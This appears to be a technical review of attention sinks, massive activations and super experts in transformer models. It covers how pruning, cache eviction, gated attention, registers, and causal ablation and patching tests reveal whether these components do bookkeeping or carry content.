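A few experts are indispensable for reasons largely unrelated to the content of the text. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls them super experts and identifies them by their extreme outputs. An expert qualifies if its largest output value is in the top 0.5% of all experts, is more than a tenth of the largest value in the model, and occurs in a layer where massive activations form. In Qwen3-30B, three experts meet these criteria, with largest values of 744, 540 and 430, while the next expert reaches only 63.5.

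The researchers removed the super experts from four models. DeepSeek-R1 took a different and harder set of tests from the other three.

| Model | Super experts | Average accuracy, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2%, 55.0% | 8.70, 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3%, 43.9% | 6.31, 10.75 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8%, 49.4% | 3.84, 6.23 |
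| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6%, 1.8% | 3.33, 5.18 |

Random removal changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only modestly even though the model could no longer solve the problems, so measuring perplexity alone would have missed most of the damage.

Super experts produce their extreme outputs on the tokens that become attention sinks, and these outputs create the massive activations. When Su and colleagues removed all three super experts from Qwen3-30B, its massive activations disappeared. The model then loses a constant that its later layers rely on, much as it does when researchers set massive activations to zero. The same experts stood out on Wikipedia articles, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code, and they stayed the same after post-training, as one would expect of bookkeeping components.

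He and colleagues use "super experts" in a different sense, to mean the most frequently used experts. An expert that does its essential work on one or two tokens per text could rank near the bottom by frequency. Frequency pruning might therefore delete it, while EAN and REAP would probably keep it because its outputs are so large. This could be why frequency pruning ruined Qwen3-Coder and Kimi-K2 when the other two methods did not. Researchers could test this guess by checking whether the deleted experts included any such experts.

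### Deleting heads that attend to the BOS token

Attention heads can sometimes be pruned by the opposite rule, which removes the heads that attend most strongly to one token. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) first removed heads one at a time from three models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Removing heads that directed most of their attention to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token barely changed accuracy. Removing heads that attended little to it had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

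They then ranked the heads by average attention to BOS and permanently deleted the highest-ranked ones. They compared this with other methods, including Wanda-SP, which is closer to the usual activity rule. Wanda-SP scores each component by multiplying the size of its weights by the size of the inputs those weights receive, then deletes the components with the lowest scores. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

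| Measure | Share removed | Unpruned | Wanda-SP | BOS sink heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests | 25% | 0.673 | 0.572 | 0.631 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 25% | 7.71 | 10.75 | 20.55 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 12.5% | 0.491 | 0.150 | 0.445 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 12.5% | 0.704 | 0.687 | 0.634 |

Deleting the sink heads preserved much more accuracy on the multiple-choice tests than Wanda-SP did, but it made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Sok and colleagues take this as a sign that perplexity is a limited measure of what a pruned model can do. The results for DeepSeek-R1 support that view, although in that case perplexity understated the damage.

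Another possible reason is the text Sok and colleagues used for the ranking. They measured attention to BOS on MMLU questions, so a head that attends mostly to BOS on exam questions would be among the first removed, even if it is useful on encyclopedia articles. This would protect accuracy on multiple-choice tests but hurt performance on other text, and it could also explain the loss on TriviaQA.

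Pruning can also cause damage that multiple-choice accuracy barely reflects. Deleting 12.5% of the heads in Qwen3-4B lowered its multiple-choice average only from 0.649 to 0.643, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 0.861 to 0.317. With Wanda-SP, GSM8K accuracy was even lower, at 0.188. On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to rank a few given answers, while a mathematics problem requires a chain of steps in which one error can make the final answer wrong.

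### Why the head can go when the token can't

Many of the same models break if someone removes the BOS token itself. The heads all remain but lose their sink, so many idle heads start adding irrelevant values at once, whereas deleting an idle head only removes an output that was almost zero.

This reasoning doesn't cover sink heads that add a constant vector, because deleting them removes the constant. FLAP, a pruning method, avoids this loss by adding back the average output of the parts it deletes. Sok and colleagues left this correction out for every method so that the results would depend only on which heads each method selected.

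Permanent deletion, unlike zeroing idle heads separately for each input, also removes heads from the texts on which they are needed.

The attention score was also less reliable for deleting whole layers. When Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers in Llama 3.1 8B, choosing them by average attention to BOS, the average multiple-choice score fell to 0.390. When they removed late layers first, without measuring anything, the score was 0.426.

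### Evicting cached tokens by attention

Methods such as H2O and SnapKV shrink a model's cache of keys and values by keeping the tokens that have received the most attention and evicting others. They are based on the assumption that accumulated attention shows which tokens the model needs.

Attention sinks are an obvious problem for this assumption. A sink ranks at the top and the model often does need it, so the method makes the right choice, but for a reason unrelated to the token's content. Accumulated attention also favours early tokens for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose every token in a text of 1,000 tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. The first token then accumulates

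1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5,

while the 500th token starts at 1/500 and accumulates about 0.69. The first token's total is about 11 times as large, although no token ever prefers it.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether extra attention makes a token more useful. They chose function tokens, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, because earlier work suggested these help a model use its context. They added a fixed bonus to the attention score of every function token in four small models. At the largest bonus, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. The larger Llama model showed preliminary signs of harm, and in OPT-1.3B gains at some distances offset losses at others.

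Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they get. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions with line breaks hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of the 21 distances they tested. In the smaller Llama model, this was true at none of them.

These results cast some doubt on eviction by attention but don't test it directly, because adding attention to a token is different from deleting the token. The intervention may also have been weak. The largest bonus was 2, which multiplies a token's term in softmax by about 7.4, so a rise of only 16% to 24% is surprisingly small. The researchers confirmed the rise only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are at distances of 40 to 90.

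### Diffusion models, whose sinks move

Whether a model needs its sink also depends on how it generates text. A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of masked or noisy tokens and revises the whole sequence over many steps. Each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the sinks in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. The sinks drifted from earlier to later positions, and their location varied by orders of magnitude more than in ordinary language models, where the sink stays near the start of the text throughout generation.

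Myrzakhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which hiding the strongest sinks during generation caused only minor losses in diffusion models. One suggested reason is that these models can gather information along other routes, because tokens attend in both directions and the model revises them repeatedly.

Myrzakhan and colleagues used this idea to prune individual weights. Standard methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT use a layer's inputs to score how much each weight matters. The researchers scaled down the inputs at sink positions before calculating these scores, so that sinks had less influence on which weights were removed. In LLaDA, this raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks by 0 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the method and the share of weights removed. With half the weights removed, the change raised Wanda's average from 52.7% to 53.2%, compared with 57.9% for the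 unpruned model.

These gains are small, and they don't show that the movement of sinks is what matters. The method averages each position's sink score over the steps, so it gives the largest discount to positions that are sinks at every step. It also deletes weights and leaves the sinks in place.

### What the calibration text leaves out

All the scores for experts and heads depend on the text used to measure them. When Lasby and colleagues pruned models using general web text instead of programming examples, the models' coding ability collapsed, and several could no longer write coherent output and scored 0%. REAP averages over just the tokens an expert handles, but this protects a specialist only if the sample contains enough text from its speciality. Super experts are less vulnerable because the same ones stand out on every kind of text.

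Calibrating on relevant text doesn't always preserve performance either. After REAP removed half of the experts in Kimi-K2, its coding score was nearly unchanged (62.4% against 63.1%), but its score on tasks that require several rounds of tool use fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, even though the calibration text included examples of tool use. The same pruning barely changed Qwen3-Coder's score on those tasks, from 38.0% to 37.1%.

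Refusing a dangerous request is another behaviour rarely needed for text about mathematics or programming. An expert or head that mattered mainly for refusals would show little activity on such text, and an activity rule would therefore delete it. The main benchmarks in these pruning studies cover knowledge, reasoning, code, writing and tool use, so they do not measure how well pruning preserves refusals. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that their method's effects on social bias and toxicity are still largely unknown, and advise developers to test a pruned model for discriminatory behaviour before deploying it.

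## Can models be trained without attention sinks and massive activations?

Researchers have trained language models with almost no attention sinks, with much smaller massive activations, or with both. Many of these models predict text as well as ordinary transformers. But most designs that remove sinks give attention heads another way to output almost nothing, and the heads use it heavily.

Ablation shows only whether a finished model relies on a component. Zeroing four massive activations ruins Llama 2 7B, but its later layers were trained with those activations present. To test whether language modelling requires them, researchers can change the design and train a new model from scratch, so that its weights can adapt. If the new model does equally well without them, they aren't required. A worse result is harder to interpret, because the new design may just need a different learning rate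 or different starting weights.

### Adding a term to the denominator

In 2023, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of softmax:

weight of token i = exp(score of i) ÷ (1 + sum of exp(score) over all tokens so far).

Suppose 100 tokens all score −10, so their exponentials add up to 0.0045. Ordinary softmax still gives each token 1% of the weight. With the extra 1 in the denominator, the 100 tokens together get only about 0.45%, and the head outputs almost nothing. This is the same as ordinary softmax with an additional slot that has a score of 0 and a value of zero.

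GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, replaces the 1 with exp(b), where each head learns its own b. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained models with this design at four sizes from 10 million to 350 million parameters. At 124 million parameters, the design reduced the share of attention on the first token from 6.0% to 0.5%, and the empty slot received 31% of all attention. The length of the first token's value vector rose from 42% to 99% of the length of later tokens' value vectors.

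That is far more than the 6.0% the first token received in the standard model. One reason may be that the standard model also sent spare attention to other tokens with short value vectors. The quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors got 36% of the standard model's attention, compared with 20% in the model with the slot.

The slot's share rose from 12% in the smallest models to about 54% in the largest, and Wang measured 34% to 48% in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The slot reduced prediction loss by only 0.0185 nats at 10 million parameters and 0.0052 at 124 million. At 350 million, the gain varied too much between training runs to tell whether this decline continued. Larger models seem to use the slot more, but they perform almost as well with an ordinary sink.

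### Explicit key and value biases

Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed giving each head a learned key and a learned value that are the same for every text. Softmax treats the pair as one more token:

output = sum over real tokens of (weight × value) + (weight on the learned key × learned value).

Unlike the empty slot in GPT-OSS, this one can add a constant vector. It also has a key, so its score depends on the current token's query. GPT-2 trained with this slot did not develop massive activations, which is what one would expect if their purpose is to supply a constant.

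Owen and colleagues reproduced the reduction in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, although its scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, were lower throughout training. The method failed in a Llama model with one billion parameters, where the largest activation was 1,512 with the biases and 1,416 without them. Average accuracy on downstream tasks fell from 50.3% to 49.6%. Attention went to the learned key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the BOS token.

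Whether the Llama model still has massive activations depends partly on how they are defined. The largest activation didn't shrink, but the median rose from 0.8 to 3.1, so the largest went from about 1,770 times the median to about 490 times, below the usual threshold of 1,000.

Rescaling the weights during training to control their variance worked better in the same Llama model. It cut the largest activation to 235 and raised accuracy to 52.5%. Combining it with the key and value biases cut the largest activation further, to 158, with an accuracy of 52.0%. Attention still concentrated on a few positions in both cases.

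### Gates that can silence a head

Gated attention leaves softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

gated output = output × sigmoid(W × current token's vector),

where W is a learned matrix. The gate can apply one number to the whole head or a separate number to each entry of its output. If the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes.

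In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared many versions of gated attention in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active on each token. The third column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
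| On the output, one per entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The restricted gate in the last row can halve a head's output but can't reduce it to zero, and the sink remained almost as strong as in the model without a gate. This is good evidence that the sink's function is to let heads output nothing. A gate on the values also can't reduce a head's output to zero for one particular token, because the gate depends on the earlier token being read rather than the current one. This gate shrank the massive activations to about an eighth of their size but left a substantial sink.

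Gating also helps for reasons other than removing the sink, since the restricted gate achieved almost half of the full gate's improvement in perplexity while leaving the sink in place. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute this part of the improvement to the extra non-linearity. Added parameters can't explain most of the gain, since the version with one gate per head adds only 1.6 million, while adding 201 million parameters in extra heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

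Sinks may be more of a problem when a model is extended to longer texts than it was trained on. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, gating made almost no difference on a long-context benchmark at 32,000 tokens (79.8% with gating, 79.5% without). After the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8% at that length and the standard one scored 31.7%.

### Why the necessity proof still holds

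Ran-Milo proved that softmax attention must form a sink on one synthetic task, in which a head has to output zero at most positions. The proof assumes that the weights on the tokens add up to one and that nothing scales the output afterwards. The first assumption doesn't hold with the GPT-OSS slot, which is effectively a sink outside the text. It also doesn't hold for sigmoid attention without normalisation, and the models that Gu and colleagues trained with it, at up to one billion parameters, had almost no sinks. Gated attention breaks the second assumption because it scales the output.

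The task therefore requires a way to output nothing. A sink on the first token is only one such way, but it is the one available in a standard softmax model.

### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

In pretrained models, massive activations usually help create attention sinks, so the two might disappear together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each.

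| Change | Perplexity | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate per head, based on the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate per head, same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
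| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation made the largest activations 7 to 42 times smaller but left plenty of sinks. Normalising a block's output before adding it to the residual stream limits how large a value the block can write there. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with

output = γ × tanh(α × input) + β,

where α, β and γ are learned. It acts on each entry separately, so one enormous entry can't shrink the others, and a model gains much less from producing one. The DynamicTanh model still used the first token as a sink, by some other route.

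The last row shows the reverse, that massive activations can exist without many sinks. When the researchers ignored prediction errors at the first 1,023 positions of each text, most sinks disappeared but the largest activation grew tenfold. Massive activations presumably do something else in that model.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for a prediction. This fits poorly with experiments by Barbero and colleagues, in which small models trained on very short texts had almost no sinks. The 7-billion-parameter models still had sinks in 42.1% of heads when trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. Model size might explain the difference, but neither group tested that.

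The researchers conclude that either phenomenon can be suppressed without harming language modelling. Their perplexity results support this in most settings, but training only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 raised perplexity to 10.6 while almost eliminating sinks (1.2% of heads). A model can also do worse on other tests without its perplexity getting worse, as the GPT-2 model with key and value biases did.

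### A disagreement about normalisation

DynamicTanh did much worse in the experiments in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In a 2-billion-parameter model, it raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, or perplexity from about 7.1 to 9.2. Training failed completely at every learning rate they tried except the lowest.

The disagreement may come from tuning. In Owen and colleagues' Llama model, DynamicTanh lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, but they had searched for suitable starting weights and found that other choices did far worse. So the poor result shows that removing normalisation or massive activations carelessly is risky, not that a model needs them.

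Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue that large values are useful because they let a model rescale everything else through normalisation. When they capped activations at 100 throughout training, the model diverged. With gated attention, even a cap of 10 increased the loss by only 0.003. A gate can also rescale a vector, so this result supports the idea that the model needs rescaling more than it needs large values.

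### Designs in released models

The same researchers compared four open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 have both attention sinks and massive activations. Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, has weaker sinks, and its largest activation is only 38.5. GPT-OSS, which uses learned slots, has neither sinks nor massive activations on real tokens. MiniMax's model also has a learned sink.

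All four models in the comparison still have what Qiu, Huang and colleagues call residual sinks, which are channels of the residual stream that are unusually large on nearly every token. These channels are constantly active but carry little meaning. In a model with about 25 billion parameters, channel 304 was always large, which made normalisation shrink the other channels. The model then multiplied channel 304 by a learned factor as low as 0.004, compared with close to 1 for most channels, so it contributed very little beyond its effect on the scale of the others.

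To replace the residual sinks as well, the researchers added a small gate after each normalisation step so that the model could rescale its vectors directly. This greatly reduced the sinks and raised the average score on eleven benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8.

### Register tokens in vision transformers

Vision transformers develop similar outliers on image patches with little detail, such as plain sky. These patches have very long vectors and spoil maps of the model's attention. Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few empty tokens, called registers, to the input. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes them as placeholders that let the model compute internally without altering the image tokens. The outliers then move from the patches to the registers.

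A model doesn't need special training to use a register. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to a small set of neurons in models that had already been trained. Activating those neurons at a different position moved the outliers there.

Researchers disagree about what registers hold. Darcet and colleagues interpreted the outliers as a global memory, where the model stores information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that registers act as fixed biases, learning values that don't depend on the image.

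*Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) cites evidence for the memory view. Simple classifiers could recognise the object in a picture from register vectors about as accurately as from the model's own summary token. But the model may not use that information, and the broadcast heads that Fesser and colleagues tested seem to read mostly a constant. Both findings could be true of the same token if its vector describes the image but the heads read mainly the vector's constant part.

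Registers in the same model can also differ in how informative they are. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate images by removing noise. Classifiers identified the object with about 90% accuracy from some registers and about 2% from others. The registers with the longest vectors were the least informative.

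These diffusion models had no outlier patches before registers were added. The researchers suggest this is because the training objective scores every patch, which leaves none free to carry extreme values. After registers were added, some registers developed very long vectors, and image quality improved in every model that worked directly on pixels. Registers made quality worse in one type of model that worked on compressed images.

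Designers can also give registers a specific function. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) adds them to each image in a sequence and uses them to collect and exchange information between images. The contents of a register therefore depend on the model and its training, and neither side of the dispute is right about all registers.

Gates only partly replace such positions. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gated attention, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate pathway for information shared by all patches, and a penalty on sharing it through attention, reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, was 60.6% with the gate, pathway and penalty, 61.0% with the gate alone and 60.2% with none of them.

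## Which causal tests separate bookkeeping from behaviour?

Training a new model can show whether a design works without sinks or massive activations. To find out what a component does in an existing model, researchers replace its output with another value and measure how the model's predictions change. The common tests differ mainly in which value they use.

| Test | What replaces the component's output | Question | Main weakness |
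|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Can the model do without everything the component adds? | Zero may be a value that later layers never meet |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs | Does the model need the output to vary? | Averaging over all tokens hides rare effects |
| Resample ablation | Its value on a random other input | Does the output have to match this input? | It adds wrong information as well as removing the right information |
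| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | How well can the model do without the component's information? | It hides a needed constant, and each component needs its own search |
| Activation patching | Its value on a chosen input | Does the component carry the difference between these two inputs? | The answer depends on the pair |
| Attribution patching | Nothing (gradients estimate the effect of patching) | Which components are worth patching? | The estimate fails where the model responds non-linearly |
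| Steering | A value pushed along some direction | Is the push enough to change behaviour? | The push may exceed anything the model does by itself |

Distinguishing a constant that the model depends on from a component that carries content takes at least two of these tests, because both can give the same result on a single test.

### Damage from the replacement itself

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's activation harms the model's performance. The replacement deletes information about the input, and it can also "spoof" later layers by making the input look like a different one, or unlike anything in the training data.

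Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement only mixes constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one.

Li and Janson compared ablation methods on every attention head and feed-forward layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing the median component came from setting its output to zero rather than from losing the information it carried.

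By this definition, removing a needed constant counts as spoofing, because a constant carries no information about the input. Optimal ablation therefore measures content well but detects bookkeeping poorly. A needed constant would show up as a difference between the effects of zero ablation and optimal ablation.

### Why zeroing and averaging disagree

Let x be a component's output on some input, r the value that replaces it, and g the sensitivity of the result to x (how much the result changes per unit of x). For small changes,

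change in the result ≈ g · (r − x).

Zeroing sets r = 0, and mean ablation sets r to the average of x. Ignoring the sign, the effects are

zero ablation: g · x

mean ablation: g · (x − average of x).

They differ by g · (average of x), which is the contribution of the constant part.

Suppose two units both have g = 1. Unit A is the nearly constant component from the earlier example, with a value of 10.1 on half of all tokens and 9.9 on the rest. Unit B has a value of 3 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.03.

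| Average size of the effect | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing, all tokens | 10 | 0.03 |
| Mean ablation, all tokens | 0.1 | 0.059 |
| Zeroing, tokens where B fires | 10 | 3 |
| Mean ablation, tokens where B fires | 0.1 | 2.97 |

Zeroing component A has more than 300 times the effect of zeroing component B. Mean ablation removes nearly all of A's lead, but A's average effect over all tokens is still larger, because B's effect is 2.97 on 1% of tokens and only 0.03 on the other 99%. B has the larger effect only under mean ablation on the tokens where it fires.

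The ranking also depends on how we average the effects. If we square each effect before averaging, as many measures of damage do, mean ablation gives A a score of 0.01 and B a score of 0.089. The ranking reverses without any change to the experiment because squaring gives more weight to rare, large effects.

Real components can resemble either unit. The massive activations in Llama 2 are like A, since setting them to zero ruins the model and setting them to their mean has no effect. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K. Zero ablation of these heads lowered GSM8K performance by 40.6%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the varying part of the heads' outputs.

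Mean ablation isn't always more useful than zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, found that practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study used zero ablation instead, and treated a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads.

### Ablations as doses

The first-order formula holds for small changes, and zeroing unit A is not a small change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to say how large it is. They take a pair of inputs with opposite answers, on which a component has the values x and x′ with midpoint m, and define the dose of any replacement v as

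dose = (v − m) ÷ (x − m).

The intact model has a dose of 1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and swapping in the other input's value gives −1. For unit A, with x = 10.1 and x′ = 9.9, zeroing is a dose of

(0 − 10) ÷ 0.1 = −100,

a hundred times as far from the midpoint as any natural value. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0. Strong steering usually means doses beyond −1.

The dose of a zero ablation depends on the pair of inputs, not on the experimenter's choice, so two components with the same zero-ablation score may have received very different doses.

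### Swapping in another input's value

Mean ablation shows that some of the variation in a component's activation matters, but not which part. Activation patching can test which part matters because the experimenter chooses how the two inputs being compared differ.

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) test each component twice, once by swapping in the wrong content and once by zeroing it. For each test, they measure how much the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one changes, square that change, and average the squares over many prompts. They then subtract the zeroing score from the swapping score. A positive difference means that wrong content changes this preference more than no content does, which they take as a sign that the component carries content.

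The first-order formula shows why the sign is informative. If the other input is chosen at random,

swap: average squared effect = g² × 2 × variance of x

zero: average squared effect = g² × (variance of x + (average of x)²).

The difference is positive when the variance exceeds the squared average. The two scores are 0.02 and 100 for unit A, and 0.18 and 0.09 for unit B, so the test separates them, with a negative difference for A and a positive one for B. However, any component with an average near zero will tend to look like a content carrier even if it has little effect, so the size of the swap effect matters as well as the sign of the difference.

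Deletion scores can understate a layer's effect, as they do for the first feed-forward layer of the smallest GPT-2. Guo, Du and Chen tested the model on facts, changing activations only at the last token of the prompt. Zero ablation ranked this layer ninth of the model's 24 attention and feed-forward layers, and two other standard scores ranked it 11th and 13th, but swapping in activations from another prompt ranked it first. When the layer's activations for "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" were replaced with those for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer fell from first place to 95th.

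They then varied what the two prompts had in common. When both asked about the same relation, such as citizenship, the effect of swapping this layer fell from 0.214 to 0.081. When both had the same subject, it fell only to 0.172. So at that position the layer seems to carry mainly information about the kind of fact the prompt asks for. The attention heads in the tenth layer showed the reverse pattern, and the effect of swapping them fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject was the same.

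### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching every component separately takes one run per component, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching gets estimates for all of them from a single backward pass, using the first-order formula

estimated effect = g · (x′ − x).

Attribution patching's estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with the results of exact patching for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large on average.

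Attribution patching is particularly inaccurate for attention sinks. Suppose a head's attention is split between a sink and one other token, and the sink's score is 9 higher. The sink's weight is then about 0.9999, and softmax is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.00012. If a patch removes the sink's lead, the weight falls by 0.5, but the estimated change is only 9 × 0.00012 ≈ 0.001. Attribution patching would therefore make the key seem almost irrelevant. *AtP* (2024) identified this failure and proposed recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

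Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature, meaning that g itself changes as x moves towards x′. For a single number, the largest missing term is

½ × curvature × (x′ − x)².

The curvature that matters comes from the layers after the component. In three model families, this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Estimates corrected for the component's own curvature were worse than uncorrected ones.

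Computing the missing term takes one more backward pass. Zhang and Wang divide it by the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can therefore limit the extra computation by estimating everything, flagging the unreliable estimates, and correcting only those. In Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step version of the correction cut the error by up to 82%.

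### Three ways to disable a sink

Removing a whole head combines several changes that researchers can make one at a time. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to a sink with value s. Let u be the average value of the other tokens, weighted by the attention they get. The head's output is

0.95 × s + 0.05 × u.

| Change | New output | Effect on a no-op head (s near zero) | Effect on a broadcast head (s large) |
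|---|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the sink | u | Output grows about 20-fold | s disappears and u takes over |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.05 × u | Almost none | s disappears |
| Remove the head | 0 | Small | s disappears |

Blocking should therefore disrupt a no-op head most. For a broadcast head, replacing the sink's value with its value from another input shows whether s is constant. Fesser and colleagues used this swap on vision models. They also check, without intervening, whether a head's outputs across tokens lie almost on a single line, as a broadcast head's do.

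*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied all three changes to the 50 heads with the strongest sinks in each of three image generators. The table gives the average change over four measures of image quality and fit to the prompt.

| Change | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise attention to sinks | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
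| Set sink values to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Remove the heads | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

Penalising the sinks did the least harm and removing the heads did the most, which doesn't fit a no-op. The heads must contribute something beyond the sink's value. One reason may be that sinks in these models are weak. In FLUX.1, a token can count as a sink if it receives ten times the average attention, which is only about 0.2% of the total in a sequence of some 4,600 tokens.

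The controls also weaken the case that sink heads are special. In Z-Image, removing the 50 heads with the strongest sinks lowered the scores by 2.36%, compared with 1.84% for 50 random heads and 1.60% for the 50 heads with the weakest sinks.

Infinity-2B, which builds an image from coarse to fine scales, depends heavily on its first token early in generation. Removing that token almost from the start cut the score on one benchmark from 64.6 to 11.4, but removing it only from the fourth scale onwards lowered the score only to 62.9. The token represents the whole image at the coarsest scale, so it probably carries content early on, and the attention it attracts doesn't show that it is bookkeeping.

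Language models look more like the no-op case. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) zeroed the first token's value only in heads that gave that token more than 75% of their attention, and concluded that the value carries no useful information in those heads.

### Freezing the normalisation step

Freezing normalisation, the test that showed how a dense latent in Gemma 2 regulates entropy, isolates what a component does by changing the length of the residual stream:

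effect through scale = total effect − effect with normalisation frozen.

Components that work this way write to the unembedding matrix's approximate nullspace. In the smallest GPT-2, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* found that this nullspace covers roughly a dozen of the 768 directions, and that confidence-regulating neurons write almost entirely to those. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found the same neurons in versions of GPT-2 that have no normalisation step for them to act through.

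Forcing a neuron to a high value is weaker evidence than removing it. When *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* forced a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 medium to high values, the normalisation scale rose sharply and the order of the candidate tokens hardly changed, as expected. But in some cases a higher activation lowered the entropy. The experiment shows what the neuron can do, but not whether the model uses it to express uncertainty.

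### Values that the model never produces

Suppose two entries of the residual stream are always equal, and a later neuron computes ReLU(first entry − second entry). The neuron then always outputs zero. If an experimenter patches only the first entry, the neuron can fire and change the model's output through a pathway that the model never uses without the patch.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural range, and showed how this can switch on hidden pathways. It is less clear how often these shifts mislead researchers in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute over this question for patches that change only part of an activation.

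One check is to measure how unusual the patched activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, computes

distance = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural ones. For a single unit, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean, which is 100 when we zero unit A. The library flags distances above 2. That makes sense for one unit, but a typical natural activation with 768 entries has a distance of about √768 ≈ 28, so without rescaling the rule would flag nearly everything.

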